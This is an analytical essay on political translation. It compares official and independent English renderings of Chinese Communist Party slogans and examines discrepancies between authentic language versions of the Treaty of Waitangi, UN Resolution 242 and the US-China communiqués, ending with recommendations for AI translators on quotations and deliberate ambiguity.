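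The Kremlin's English version of the 24 February speech also uses "special military operation". Here the close translation matches the government's preferred English, so a translator can follow both. With *douzheng* the two often differ, and the translator has to decide how much weight to give the government's English.

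## Government set phrases and official renderings

A government knows best what it meant by a slogan, but its official English translation can still be disputed. A dictionary may give the original word a different sense, and an analyst who has followed the slogan for years may suspect that officials chose the English to reassure foreigners. The best-studied case is the Chinese Communist Party, which standardizes its phrases with unusual care and translates them itself. Scholars have compared its translations with the Chinese.

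### How a phrase becomes fixed

Rolland explains in *Beijing's Vision for a Reshaped International Order* (2018) that set phrases (*tifa*) are meant to indicate the party line. Michael Schoenhals showed in *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992) that the party governs partly by prescribing some formulations and forbidding others.

An important phrase usually gains official status in stages. A leader uses it in a speech or report, party newspapers repeat and explain it, and eventually it may enter a constitution. The phrase that officials now translate as "community with a shared future for mankind" appeared in November 2012 in a party congress report by Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. It entered the party's constitution in 2017 and the state's in 2018.

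Chinese officials copy set phrases exactly, so when drafters alter one, the change is unlikely to be an accident. It is better evidence of a new policy than a similar change would be elsewhere, where a politician who promises "fair taxes" one week and "fairer taxes" the next may only be varying the wording.

Zhang (2026), in *Transformación y permanencia*, compared the Chinese and official Spanish texts of the 2012, 2017 and 2022 party congress reports. On Hong Kong, the 2012 report used the formula "Hong Kong people governing Hong Kong" (港人治港). The 2017 report added that patriots should form the main body of those people. The 2022 report, which followed mass protests in 2019 and a national security law in 2020, has "patriots governing Hong Kong" (爱国者治港). It also keeps the older phrase, so the party added a test of loyalty without formally withdrawing the promise of local rule. A translator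 who wrote "local self-government" each time would have hidden the change.

Official translators mostly keep the rest of the vocabulary steady, so foreign readers have a chance of noticing such a change. Zhang collected 170 occurrences of political terms by hand and checked the selection against an official database of more than 50,000 multilingual entries. Twenty-four terms recurred, and 19 of them had the same Spanish translation every time. "One country, two systems", for example, is translated as *un país con dos sistemas* all 18 times. Zhang quotes Chen Mingming, a language expert at the foreign ministry, as saying that translators should keep to the established versions of major concepts.

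Of the five terms that varied, four differed only in drafting. In one case the 2022 translators added a bracketed explanation to the "four consciousnesses", a slogan about political loyalty, so official translators sometimes write notes too.

The fifth was 依法治国, "governing the country according to law". In Spanish it was *administración del país según la ley* in Hu's report and *gobernación del país según la ley* in both of Xi's. Zhang links the change to a broader idea of law under Xi, and mentions of the phrase did rise from three in 2012 to 19 in 2017, before falling to nine in 2022. But the Chinese phrase stayed the same, and the official Spanish title of Xi's collected speeches, *La gobernación y administración de China*, uses both words, so the translators may have changed the wording only for style. Either way, people who read only Spanish would see a new phrase, even though the party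 had kept the old one.

### Who writes the official English

Several party bodies share translation work, including the Central Committee's Institute of Party History and Literature and the China International Communications Group (also known as the China Foreign Languages Publishing Administration). The group's Foreign Languages Press publishes *The Governance of China*, the English edition of Xi's speeches.

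Normally, Chinese translators draft a political text, native speakers of English polish it, and senior Chinese specialists correct and approve the final version. An important text has at least two final checkers. Huang Youyi, a former vice director of the agency, described this process in an interview for *Institutional versus individual translations of Chinese political texts* (Pan, Kim and Li, 2020). He said that the agency had no written rules for political documents, but that faithfulness came first and translators could add nothing personal. He also said that readers used to be mostly China specialists who knew the jargon, but translations now had to be "down to earth" enough for ordinary foreigners.

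Yang (2023) reports in *A Corpus-based CDA Study of Ideological Mediation through Translation Shifts* that the translators of *The Governance of China* had guidelines from the publisher on format and consistent wording.

Chinese professionals also argue about the results. In 2010 Wu, a professor of translation in Beijing, complained that the official English version of that year's government work report was full of redundancy. Wang, a senior in-house translator, replied that Wu had considered the language but ignored the political factors.

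The agency doesn't always reach foreign readers first. Rogier Creemers, a Belgian scholar then at Oxford, translated the documents of two Central Committee meetings in 2013 and 2014 and published them on his blog. He thought foreign observers needed them quickly and the Chinese government was too slow. The agency didn't usually translate documents from these meetings, partly because it was short of translators. But its officials found that Creemers's version had become the only international source, and they believed it contained errors. They then produced their own translations in several languages.

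### "A community with a shared future for mankind"

Word for word, 人类命运共同体 is "humankind, fate, common body". The last part, *gongtongti*, is fairly easy to translate. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Lost in Translation*, it literally means "common entity" and spread in Chinese from the 1950s mostly as a translation of the English "community". The disagreement is about *mingyun* (命运), which dictionaries translate as "fate" or "destiny".

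The official English rendering has changed repeatedly. The following versions come from a longer list that Xu and Fang (2020) compiled to study how the English-language press received the phrase.

| Date | Occasion | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Eighteenth party congress | "a community of common destiny" |
| March 2014 | Xi's speech at UNESCO | "community of shared destiny" |
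| March 2015 | Government work report | "a community with a common future" |
| September 2015 | Xi's speech at the United Nations | "a Community of Shared Future for Mankind" |
| March 2016 | Government work report, on Taiwan | "a cross-straits community of common destiny" |
| October 2017 | Nineteenth party congress | "a community with a shared future for mankind" |
| March 2019 | Government work report | "a human community with a shared future" |

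The Chinese words for "community of common destiny", 命运共同体, stayed the same while the English changed. Stella Chen, in *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, suggests that officials dropped "destiny" from the English because it sounded inevitable and could remind foreigners of expansionist talk about co-prosperity. The 2016 report still used "destiny" for Taiwan, perhaps because the drafters were less concerned about sounding inevitable there or because the translators were keeping an older phrase for an older policy. In March 2023 the state magazine Beijing Review still described the exact English wording as a matter of some discussion, and by December 2025 an interview in China Daily used "humanity" instead of "mankind".

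Stella Chen calls "future" a poor translation of *mingyun*, and official usage gives that view some support. The entry for the slogan in Xi'an International Studies University's *Community of Shared Future* uses "future" for *mingyun* within the slogan but "destiny" when the word stands alone a few lines later. An English version of an article by the foreign minister, Wang (2025), likewise uses "shared future" in the slogan and "destinies" in the same sentence. Translators evidently still think *mingyun* means "destiny" and reserve "future" for the set phrase.

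The official version also has scholarly defenders. The Chinese philosopher Zang and the Australian scholar Boer (2019) discussed the translation in a Chinese journal. Boer saw many potential problems with "common destiny", and Zang thought the 2017 version was closer to the original meaning. The Xi'an entry implicitly contains a good argument for this position. Its Chinese text says that a country's *mingyun* should be in the hands of its own people. If people can take charge of their *mingyun*, it isn't quite destiny in the English sense of something already decided. "Future" avoids that mistake but loses the idea that countries will prosper or suffer together. "Shared fortunes" might be closer than either, although no government uses it.

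Outside analysts are mostly interested in the policy behind the phrase. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Community of Common Destiny For All Mankind* explains it as a plan to use global interdependence to reshape the international order in China's favour, with China at the hub and American alliances gone. That may be a good account of the party's aims, but the words themselves don't say it. A translator who wrote "a China-centred world order" would be giving readers an analyst's conclusion instead of the wording it was drawn from.

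"Shared future" is the name readers will find in Chinese diplomatic documents, but they may dismiss it as a platitude. "Common destiny" keeps the stronger image, though English readers may hear a threat in it that Chinese readers wouldn't. Xu and Fang's samples from the foreign press contain both reactions. One writer called Xi's talk of a common destiny in Asia a "subtle threat", while another wondered what a shared future for mankind was "and should we care?" A reader who searched English texts for "common destiny" might also conclude that the party had given up the idea around 2015.

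Even bland wording can become politically loaded. Stella Chen reports that in June 2020, India and five Western countries objected to the words "shared vision for a common future" in a United Nations draft because they reflected Chinese political phraseology. China counts such texts as support. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said in December 2023 that General Assembly resolutions had included the concept for seven years in a row, according to a bilingual transcript on the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's website. A diplomat who mistook the official English for an ordinary expression of goodwill could therefore endorse a Chinese policy by accident.

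### *Xuanchuan*: "propaganda" or "publicity"

The two characters of *xuanchuan* (宣传) mean roughly "announce" and "pass on". Bilingual dictionaries give both "propaganda" and "publicity". The Chinese word covers film promotion, anti-smoking campaigns and the party's ideological work, and it doesn't imply that the message is false.

The party used to accept the word "propaganda" in English. Lenin's followers regarded propaganda as honourable work, and the official English edition of Mao's *Selected Works* (1965) says the Red Army fought to "conduct propaganda among the masses". But English speakers had associated the word with lies since the First World War, and officials began to replace it during the 1990s. The Central Propaganda Department (中央宣传部), which supervises the media and ideological education, became the "Publicity Department" in English but kept its Chinese name.

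Scholars in China often follow the official practice. Pan and colleagues write of "international publicity" and "publicity-oriented" translation, even though they criticise official translators for softening political language. Analysts abroad generally prefer the older word, "propaganda". In *Marketing Dictatorship* (2008), the New Zealand political scientist Anne-Marie Brady argued that propaganda had become central to the party's hold on power after the crackdown of 1989.

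The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department can tell editors what not to print, and in 2018 it took direct control of the film and press industries. Its official English name avoids the negative connotation of "propaganda" but suggests an office that writes press releases, so readers may not realise how powerful the department is. "Propaganda Department" conveys that power better, but it implies that the department's own officials think of their work as deception.

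For this department the older translation is more informative, as long as the translator also gives the official English name so that readers can recognise it elsewhere. A film studio's *xuanchuan* is publicity rather than propaganda, and a health ministry's leaflets are public information. The choice depends mainly on who is doing the *xuanchuan*, unlike in the dispute over "destiny", so translators can't settle it with a dictionary or a general instruction from the party.

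### *Taoguang yanghui*: "hide and bide"

*Taoguang yanghui* (韬光养晦), the most contentious of the three, literally means something like "sheathe the light and nurture obscurity". In the sixth century, the writer Xiao Tong used the first half to describe sages who hid their light, in a preface to the work of a poet famous for leaving office to live on a farm. The standard modern Chinese dictionary defines the whole idiom as hiding one's talents.

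Deng Xiaoping applied the phrase 韬光养晦 (taoguang yanghui) to foreign policy after 1989, when China was isolated and communist governments were collapsing in Europe. Chinese officials now usually translate it as "keep a low profile". The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military in the 2000s used "hide our capacities and bide our time", which journalists shortened to "hide and bide". That version sounds like an admission that China is concealing its strength until it is ready to use it.

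In 2010 Xiong Guangkai, a retired general, criticised the American version in an article on the diplomatic importance of translating the phrase correctly. That December Dai Bingguo, then China's most senior diplomat, said suspicions of a plot behind the phrase were groundless. According to Dai, Deng had meant that China should be modest and prudent and should not seek leadership, expansion or hegemony.

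The dictionary partly supports both sides. The idiom does include hiding, which "keep a low profile" makes sound more like good manners than concealment. "Bide our time" isn't in the four characters, but Deng's use of the phrase did include waiting. According to the official chronicle of his life, he said in April 1992 that China would have to work in this way for some more years before it could become a sizeable political force, and that its words would then carry different weight abroad. The American version is therefore a poor translation of the idiom but a reasonable summary of how Deng used it.

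Neither the idiom nor Deng's sentence implies lying about one's aims. A country may keep quiet because it is weak, because boasting is dangerous or because it plans to attack later, and the phrase is compatible with all three. *The Long Game* (2021), by the American scholar Rush Doshi, argues from a wide range of party texts that the phrase was part of a strategy to blunt American power while China was the weaker side. Even if he is right, the evidence comes from those other texts and from what China did, so translators should not try to build his conclusion into their rendering of the four-character phrase.

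"Keep a low profile" is natural English and fits Dai's explanation, but it loses the idea of concealment. "Hide and bide" restores that idea but also adds a motive. "Hide our light" would keep the image without the motive, and a note could quote Deng's sentence from 1992.

The phrase's later history also shows how much a single word can matter. Deng's idiom is paired with 有所作为, "get something done". In July 2009 Hu told China's ambassadors to uphold Deng's idiom and "actively" (积极) get something done. Doshi treats the added adverb as a turning point towards a more assertive policy. In 2013 Xi went further and began to speak of "striving for achievement".

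### Comparing official English with the Chinese

The three terms are famous, so they may not be typical. Corpus studies, which use software to compare large collections of text, give a broader picture of what official translators do.

Pan and colleagues used the six documents that both Creemers and the official agency had translated, about 42,000 words of Chinese. They used software to find words that were unusually common in the official English compared with Creemers's. They narrowed these to six ("we", "will", "need", "improve", "officials" and "people's") and looked up the Chinese behind them. For five of the six, they counted 577 places where the official version departed from the Chinese, or about one for every 73 Chinese words, compared with seven in Creemers's.

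Most of the departures made the party sound gentler. In 205 cases the translators used "need" or "will" where the Chinese was blunter. For instance, an order to lower officials, which Creemers translated as "Firmly establish the idea", became "We need to keep firmly in mind". Another 79 cases involved the names of groups, such as "officials" for "cadres" (干部) and "common people" for "the masses" (群众). The remaining 293 used "improve" for verbs that the researchers translate literally as "perfect" and "complete".

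The contrast between 577 and seven is less dramatic than it looks. The researchers chose words because the official version used them much more than Creemers did, which almost guaranteed a large gap. If they had started from words that Creemers favoured, they might have found more departures in his translation. Their standard of literalness is also debatable. English readers may find it absurd that a ministry will "perfect" its accounting system, so "improve" is arguably the better translation. The change from commands to "we need to" is stronger evidence of softening, because it changes who readers think is being told to do what.

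Yang studied 91 of Xi's speeches to Chinese officials and party members in the first two volumes of *The Governance of China* and marked where the English differed from a literal translation. The translators rendered only 6% of the uses of *tongzhi* (同志) as "comrade" and omitted over half, though these were not repetitions. They kept "cadre" in 0.4% of cases and "the masses" in about 10%. In one speech, Xi uses *douzheng* ("struggle") when he says that "we" will carry on a "great struggle with many new historical characteristics", but the English version reads only "The road ahead will be full of new challenges."

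However, the official translators didn't soften everything. Yang found that they tended to use stronger forms of obligation when Xi discussed misconduct by officials. They mostly kept the language of fighting when the subject was corruption but partly toned it down when it was poverty. They also wrote "our people" 24 times, although the Chinese speeches never attach "our" directly to "people". The English therefore makes the party seem sterner with its own officials and closer to the public than the Chinese does. Yang classified all the cases alone, so another researcher might classify some differently. But a general preference for smooth English wouldn't explain why the translators treated corruption and poverty differently.

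Style explains some changes. Yang found that translators left out 23 of 47 uses of an adverb meaning "firmly" or "unswervingly" where repetition wasn't the reason. Huang, who helped finalise the book, has said that translators from Chinese into English should take out the adverbs because they sound wrong in English. That is sensible advice for ordinary official prose, but it would be risky for set phrases, since Hu's change to Deng's formula in 2009 consisted of one adverb.

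Other governments' translations raise the same problem. Pan and colleagues cite Munday's 2007 study of official Cuban translations of a proclamation by Fidel Castro. The translations departed from Castro's voice in how they presented who was acting on whom. Munday thought the translators might have made some of these changes almost without noticing, rather than because of government policy. The same could be true of many Chinese examples, since a corpus doesn't show why translators chose their wording.

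### Whose English should a translator use?

One reason to use the official rendering is that the government wrote the phrase and knows what it intended, and several experienced people have checked its English. Using the same version everywhere also lets readers connect one document with another. If every newspaper invented its own translation of "one country, two systems", few people would recognise it as a single policy.

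The case against the official rendering is that the agency translates to win a hearing abroad, even when the Chinese text is a set of instructions to party members, like the documents Pan and colleagues studied. Huang wrote in 2015 that China needed to strengthen its own discourse abroad to "create a favourable international public opinion environment". That aim isn't sinister, but someone who relies on the agency's English to find out what the government tells its own officials may get a version adapted for foreigners.

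Independent translators have biases too, so a harsher translation isn't automatically more honest. Creemers said he tried to be neutral and as literal as possible, but the Pentagon is not a disinterested reader of Chinese strategy. The Center for Strategic Translation says it trains specialists to guide American relations with China.

The state should have final say over the Chinese wording of its formula, and translators should consider its account of what it meant. But it has no special authority over what "destiny" or "publicity" suggests to English speakers. If Chen is right about why the party dropped "destiny", the party accepted this when it changed the English to suit foreign readers. Dictionaries show which senses a word can have. Analysts can explain how a government has used it, but their explanation belongs in a note.

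A translator working from the Chinese can use the official rendering when it is close to the original, as "one country, two systems" is. When it isn't, the translator can give a close version and add the official one at first mention, as in "a community of common destiny for mankind (in official English, 'a community with a shared future for mankind')". This is slightly clumsy, but it lets readers recognise the phrase in both forms. Anyone quoting a document that the government itself issued in English should reproduce its words exactly, because the English wording is the government's own.

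People who teach or test AI translation face a similar choice. *Adapting AI-Assisted Translation Didactics for Chinese–English Political Translation* (2026) describes a course in which students work with AI tools, draw on authoritative Chinese terminology and compare the results with official versions. This is a good way to learn the established names. But if teachers treat the official version as the answer key, a student whose AI tool writes "cadres" and "the masses" may lose marks for staying closer to the Chinese.

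## Treaties in several languages and deliberate ambiguity

Governments commonly conclude treaties in two or more languages and give each version equal force. Each version is then an authentic text, meaning that the parties accept it as legally authoritative. A reader who distrusts the official English translation of a congress report can check the Chinese, but a treaty often has no single original. A translator has much less freedom with authentic texts than with a slogan, because the parties have already settled the wording in each language, sometimes after long argument over a single verb.

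### How lawyers read a treaty in two languages

The usual rule is Article 33 of the United Nations' 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Someone applying it works in roughly this order.

1. Establish which versions are authentic. The treaty usually names them. Another translation counts only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree.
2. Treat the authentic texts as equal, unless the parties have chosen one to prevail when they differ.
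3. Presume that each term has the same meaning in every authentic text.
4. If the texts seem to differ, apply the ordinary rules of interpretation. These look to the ordinary meaning of the words in context, the treaty's object and purpose, and the parties' later practice. If the meaning is still unclear, they allow recourse to the negotiating record.
5. If a difference remains, adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose.

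An official version of a treaty isn't always authentic. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 draft on which the Convention is based, gives the example of the peace treaty with Italy after the Second World War. Its Italian text was official, but only the French, English and Russian texts were authentic. Some governments agree that a text in a neutral language will prevail if the versions diverge. Japan and Ethiopia chose French for this purpose in their 1957 treaty of friendship, which they concluded in Japanese, Amharic and French.

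The commission insisted that a treaty in several languages is still one treaty with one set of terms, so an interpreter can't pick the more convenient version. It considered a presumption in favour of the clearer text, or of the language in which negotiators had drafted the treaty, but decided that either presumption might go too far. It also declined to make a general rule out of a 1924 judgment in which the Permanent Court of International Justice adopted the narrower of two meanings because that meaning fitted both the English and the French.

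The Cambridge International Law Journal defends giving equal weight to a version that the negotiators never worked on, using an investment treaty between Slovakia and Mexico as an example. Even if officials negotiated in English, the Mexican Senate considered and approved the Spanish text, and Slovak legislators presumably read the Slovak one. Those versions are the best evidence of what each country thought it was accepting.

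Article 33 works less well on deliberate ambiguity. Applying it means looking for the parties' common intention, but parties who leave a phrase open on purpose may have had no common intention on that point beyond leaving it open. It also leads to a single meaning because a court has to decide the case, which a translator doesn't have to do.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

Māori chiefs (*rangatira*) and representatives of the British Crown first signed the Treaty of Waitangi in northern New Zealand in February 1840. According to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, William Hobson, the Crown's representative, and his secretary James Freeman wrote the first English draft. The missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward translated the finished draft into Māori overnight. Most of the chiefs signed the Māori text.

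The Waitangi Tribunal's *English text* gives both the English and Māori versions of the Treaty of Waitangi, along with a modern English translation of the Māori text by Hugh Kawharu, a scholar and former member of the Tribunal.

| Subject | English text | Māori text | Kawharu's translation of the Māori |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs give the Queen | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | *te Kawanatanga katoa* | "the complete government" |
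| What the Queen guarantees | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" | *te tino rangatiratanga* | "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" |
| What the guarantee covers | "Lands and Estates Forests Fisheries and other properties" | *o ratou wenua o ratou kainga me o ratou taonga katoa* | "their lands, villages and all their treasures" |

*Kawanatanga* comes from *kawana*, a Māori form of the English word "governor", and means something like "governorship". *Rangatiratanga* is the authority of a chief, and *tino* strengthens it. In the English text, the chiefs give up sovereignty but keep their property, as landowners under someone else's government would. In the Māori text, they give up governorship but keep their chiefly authority, so they could still be rulers.

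Kawharu wanted to show how Māori would have understood the text, and he needed eleven notes to explain a preamble and three short articles. In one note he argues that the signatories had no experience or precedent from which to understand "government" as sovereignty. In another he explains that *taonga* ("treasures") includes sacred places and ancestral lore, which an English lawyer was unlikely to include under "other properties".

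*Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) summarises a report on these events by the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission of inquiry into Māori claims against the Crown. The Tribunal found that Britain intended to acquire sovereignty but didn't explain this to the chiefs. Hobson and his agents described a governor who would control British subjects and so protect Māori. The chiefs agreed to that and expected to be the governor's equals. The Tribunal reasoned that because Britain had drafted and explained the treaty, it was responsible for making its intentions clear.

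The finding covers only the February 1840 signings in the Bay of Islands and Hokianga, which account for about 115 of the more than 500 signatories. The Tribunal did not decide how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises today. NZ Herald notes that the finding reversed statements in earlier Tribunal reports that Māori had ceded sovereignty. A later Tribunal panel declined to apply the finding to a claim about a trade agreement, according to the Māori advocacy group Ngā Toki Whakarururanga (2024).

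People who believe that the chiefs ceded sovereignty can also point to the Māori text. Even in Kawharu's translation, the chiefs give the government of their land "absolutely" and "for ever", which is strong language if they were granting power only over settlers. Āpirana Ngata, a leading Māori politician, argued in a 1922 explanation of the treaty that the Māori wording completely transferred the authority to govern.

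The historian and lawyer Ned Fletcher reads the texts as consistent. The University of Auckland's *Ned Fletcher* (2023) reports that he accepts the precedence of the Māori text but argues that "sovereignty" in the English draft meant authority over British settlers only. His *There's no clash between Te Tiriti and the Treaty* explains that the drafters thought British sovereignty compatible with continued Māori self-government. Article 33 calls for this kind of reconciliation, though Fletcher's reading depends on giving "sovereignty" a narrower sense than most modern readers would.

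Governments have rejected the idea that the Crown's authority is still in question. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, quotes Paul Goldsmith, as minister for treaty negotiations, saying "The Crown is sovereign" and reports him adding that it represents the democratic will of New Zealanders today. His claim is about the present, so it can be true even if the Tribunal is right about 1840.

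Goldsmith was objecting to a clause that the previous government had included in a draft settlement with the tribe Te Whānau-ā-Apanui in 2023. In it, the tribe asserted that it was a sovereign nation and the Crown asserted its own sovereignty. The clause openly records a disagreement that the treaty's two texts had hidden. In June 2026, Goldsmith did not rule out discussing such clauses in future negotiations (Te Ao Māori News, *Goldsmith rejects claims Crown Māori relations are worsening*, 2026).

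The Vienna Convention doesn't formally govern New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi, because it applies only to agreements between states made after it came into force in 1980. People dispute whether the chiefs of 1840 counted as sovereigns under the law of the time. Article 33 is still a useful comparison, because the Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975 reproduces both texts and leaves the Tribunal to deal with the differences.

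### "Territories" and "the territories"

In June 1967, Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank including East Jerusalem, and the Golan Heights. That November, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 242*. One of its principles for peace is the "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has *retrait des forces armées israéliennes des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit*.

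The English has no article before "territories", so it doesn't specify whether Israel should leave all of them. The French has *des* before *territoires*, a contraction of *de* and *les* ("from the"), which naturally suggests all of them. French also allows *de territoires occupés*, without the definite article, but a French reader might take that to mean only some territories.

The UN's *Security Council Official Records, Twenty-Second Year, 1382nd Meeting* (1967) shows that delegates disagreed about what the draft meant. India's representative understood it to require withdrawal from "all the territories" and named them, though he accepted that the parties might agree on mutual adjustments. The Soviet representative shared that reading. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, answered that India was reading words into the text that the drafters had deliberately left out. Lord Caradon, the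 British sponsor, said that each delegation "rightly speaks only for itself".

France's representative argued that the French text was equally authentic and left no room for ambiguity. The 1977 journal note *The Authoritativeness of the English and French Texts of Security Council Resolution* supports the first claim. English and French were the Council's two working languages in 1967, so Britain's drafting in English did not give the English text priority. But the note concludes that the records don't show whether the Council intended total withdrawal.

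There is a neat argument for total withdrawal from the two texts together. The English permits either a total or a partial withdrawal, while the French appears to permit only a total one. The only meaning they share is therefore total:

{total, partial} ∩ {total} = {total}

The argument depends on the French article reflecting a decision by the Council. If a translator added it only because the French sounded better that way, it is poor evidence of what fifteen governments agreed to.

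Each side also relies on the rest of the resolution. In *Conceived in Law*, the Canadian legal scholar Michael Lynk argues that the debates and the background of international law make the duty to withdraw clear. The preamble, which emphasises "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war", supports his case. The Israeli jurist Ruth Lapidoth instead stresses the reference to "secure and recognized boundaries". Lapidoth (2011) reads the resolution as requiring the parties to negotiate, and Israel to withdraw to the boundaries they agree on.

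The resolution is not a treaty, since the Council adopted it by vote and Israel and its neighbours didn't sign it. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice said that the Vienna rules can guide the reading of Security Council resolutions, but that interpreters must also consider how the Council makes them. Delegates' statements and the circumstances of the vote therefore matter, which makes it harder to settle the dispute by comparing two articles.

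### "Acknowledges" and *chengren*

In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The Chinese text uses *renshi dao* (认识到), which means roughly "is aware" or "realises". When the two governments established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, their new communiqué again used "acknowledges" in English. In the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Communique* (1979), the United States acknowledges "the Chinese position" that there is only one China and that Taiwan belongs to it, but the Chinese text uses the verb *chengren* (承认) instead.

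In the 1979 communiqué, the United States "recognizes" the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China and "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan. The Chinese text uses *chengren* for both verbs. *Chengren* can mean "acknowledge" or "admit", but it is also the normal diplomatic word for "recognise", so a reader of the Chinese text can't see the distinction Washington relies on.

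American officials noticed the change too late to do much about it. Michel Oksenberg, the China specialist for President Carter's national security adviser, told the adviser in *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (Oksenberg, 1979) that the White House had worked entirely from the English text and never seen the Chinese. If critics complained, he suggested replying that both governments had worked from the English, that the United States had signed no documents and the English expressed its view, and that Britain had also accepted *chengren* in its own communiqué and translated it as "acknowledge".

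Those replies are reasonable, but historians' notes to the memo weaken them a little. An American diplomat in Beijing had spotted the verb on 15 December 1978, in a Chinese text he received after a meeting with Deng Xiaoping. His office did not raise it with Washington. The Chinese had given assurances that the choice of verb had no substantive significance, several dictionaries supported this, and the announcement was imminent.

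The American position has stayed the same. The encyclopedia article *Joint Communiqué on the Establishment of Diplomatic Relations* quotes Warren Christopher, then deputy secretary of state, telling the Senate that the United States regarded the English text as binding. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Communique* (1982) distinguishes "acknowledge" from "recognize" in English. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) says that China's premier, Zhou Enlai, pointed out the legal difference between the two verbs in October 1971.

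Beijing treats the communiqués as American commitments to the principle that Taiwan belongs to China, and the Chinese wording supports that reading. *Translation and violence*, published in Pearls and Irritations, reports that the Chinese text of Australia's 1972 communiqué also uses *chengren* for "acknowledges". This suggests that Chinese diplomats were following an established formula in 1979, although they had accepted *renshi dao* seven years earlier. Gregory Clark, a former Australian diplomat, thinks *chengren* comes close to recognition anyway (*China-US recognition*).

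The US government regards the communiqués as political statements and doesn't list them among its treaties. The title "communiqué" alone doesn't settle whether they are treaties, since under the Convention an agreement can be a treaty whatever the parties call it. Neither document has a clause naming its authentic languages or saying which one prevails, so each government can keep quoting its own version.

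### Telling ambiguity from error

Mismatched texts can look alike on the page and have quite different causes. The evidence is mostly in the history of the drafting.

Deliberate ambiguity is usually visible within a single language. Resolution 242 is ambiguous in English, even without comparison to the French. Clearer wording was available. Latin American countries had proposed "all the territories" in July, and Argentina's representative told the Council that he would have preferred it. He wanted a fuller withdrawal clause and Eban did not, but they agreed that the adopted text lacked that wording. Delegates gave incompatible readings at the meeting, and the sponsor declined to choose between them. "Acknowledges" has a similar history, because American negotiators could have used "recognizes", as they did elsewhere in the same document.

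An accidental mismatch comes from differences between languages. Each version is normal in its own language, and there is no sign that anybody wanted the difference. The French article in Resolution 242 is probably an example, although no one has shown why the translators chose *des*. Such a mismatch can quickly become a political position. France's representative relied on the article minutes after the vote.

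A competent reader of both languages at the time would have rejected a mistranslated word. The treaty that Italy and Ethiopia signed at Wuchale in 1889 is a clear case. The Amharic text allowed the Ethiopian emperor to conduct his foreign relations through the Italian government, while the Italian text required him to. Italy claimed a protectorate based on its version, and the two countries went to war.

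Earlier translations help to identify a mistranslation. In 1835, northern chiefs signed a declaration of independence whose Māori text uses *kingitanga* and *mana* for sovereign power, so Williams had stronger words than *kawanatanga* available in 1840. Historians disagree about whether he made a mistake, did his best with an unfamiliar idea, or chose a weaker word so that the chiefs would sign. Even if he weakened it on purpose, that would not be deliberate ambiguity in the sense used here, because the chiefs could not have agreed to leave open a question they didn't know existed.

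The Chinese text of 1979 is harder to classify. Dictionaries give "acknowledge" for *chengren*, so the word isn't a plain mistranslation. But it is broader than the carefully limited English, so the translation lost a distinction that *renshi dao* would have kept.

### What a machine should do

A system that recognises a quotation from a document with several authentic texts should look up the version in the target language and use it. If a French newspaper quotes Resolution 242, for example, a fresh English translation would probably have "from the occupied territories", which adds an article that the English text lacks. The reader would get a false quotation of one of the most closely studied sentences in diplomacy. Looking the text up is safer than relying on the model's memory, because the model has learned from many loose paraphrases as well as the document itself.

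Even the UN's human translators had trouble with the article in *des territoires occupés*. France's representative based his argument on that article, but in the English record he says that the phrase "indisputably corresponds to the expression 'occupied territories'", which has no article.

Translators should treat a speaker's own words differently from a quotation. If a Chinese spokesperson reads out the 1979 communiqué, the translation should use "acknowledges", as the official English text does. If the spokesperson says in their own words that Washington *chengren* that Taiwan is part of China, the natural translation is "recognises", because that is the claim the speaker is making. "Acknowledges" would soften the claim and hide the disagreement. The translator can add a note that the English communiqué uses a different verb.

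The Treaty of Waitangi requires another exception. Someone who asks for a translation of the Māori text wants to know what the chiefs read or heard, and people dispute whether the English treaty has the same meaning. The system should therefore translate the Māori afresh, as Kawharu did, rather than paste in the English treaty. It should label the result as a modern translation and mention that a separate English text exists.

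An AI translator should also preserve the drafters' deliberate ambiguity. It should not add "all" or "some" to Resolution 242, however strong it finds the legal argument for either. Earlier, Newmark's advice to translate vague passages literally seemed safer than Nord's preference for one clear reading. Deliberate ambiguity is the strongest case for Newmark's advice, because a translator who picks a reading takes a side on a question the parties chose to leave unresolved. If the user asks what the phrase means, the system can explain both readings and who holds them, separately from the translation.

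Sometimes the target language forces a choice, and the translator should then tell readers. The UN's German translation service did this well with Security Council *Resolution 242*. Its translation is not an authentic text, because German is not an official UN language. It reads *aus (den) Gebieten*, "from (the) territories", and a translator's footnote gives the English as "from territories" and the French as *des territoires*. German grammar allowed the phrase with or without the article, but neither version could match both authentic texts, so the translators showed readers the difference. A language model could easily produce the same brackets and footnote.

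### When a language leaves no neutral option

Translators can't preserve the ambiguity in many individual sentences, because every language requires its speakers to specify things that others leave out. English "we" doesn't show whether the speaker includes the listener. Māori has no equivalent word, so for a group of three or more, a translator must choose between *tātou*, which includes the listener, and *mātou*, which doesn't. The Māori treaty uses *matou* where the chiefs declare that they accept it, which excludes Hobson. If a politician tells a mixed audience in English that "we will govern this land" without making clear who "we" are, someone translating the sentence into Māori has to decide whether the listeners are included.

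Russian and Chinese have no articles, so a translator can leave "territories" as ambiguous in those languages as it is in English. But someone translating a Chinese phrase into English has to decide whether to write "the", and often whether the noun is singular or plural.

The famous cases support the objection less than one might expect. Chinese had a suitable verb for "acknowledges" in 1972 and still had it in 1979. Māori had stronger words for sovereignty, and Hobson's party could have explained the idea aloud, since they spent a day discussing the treaty with the chiefs. Grammar came close to forcing the translators' choice only with the French article, and even there they had a second option with the opposite slant.

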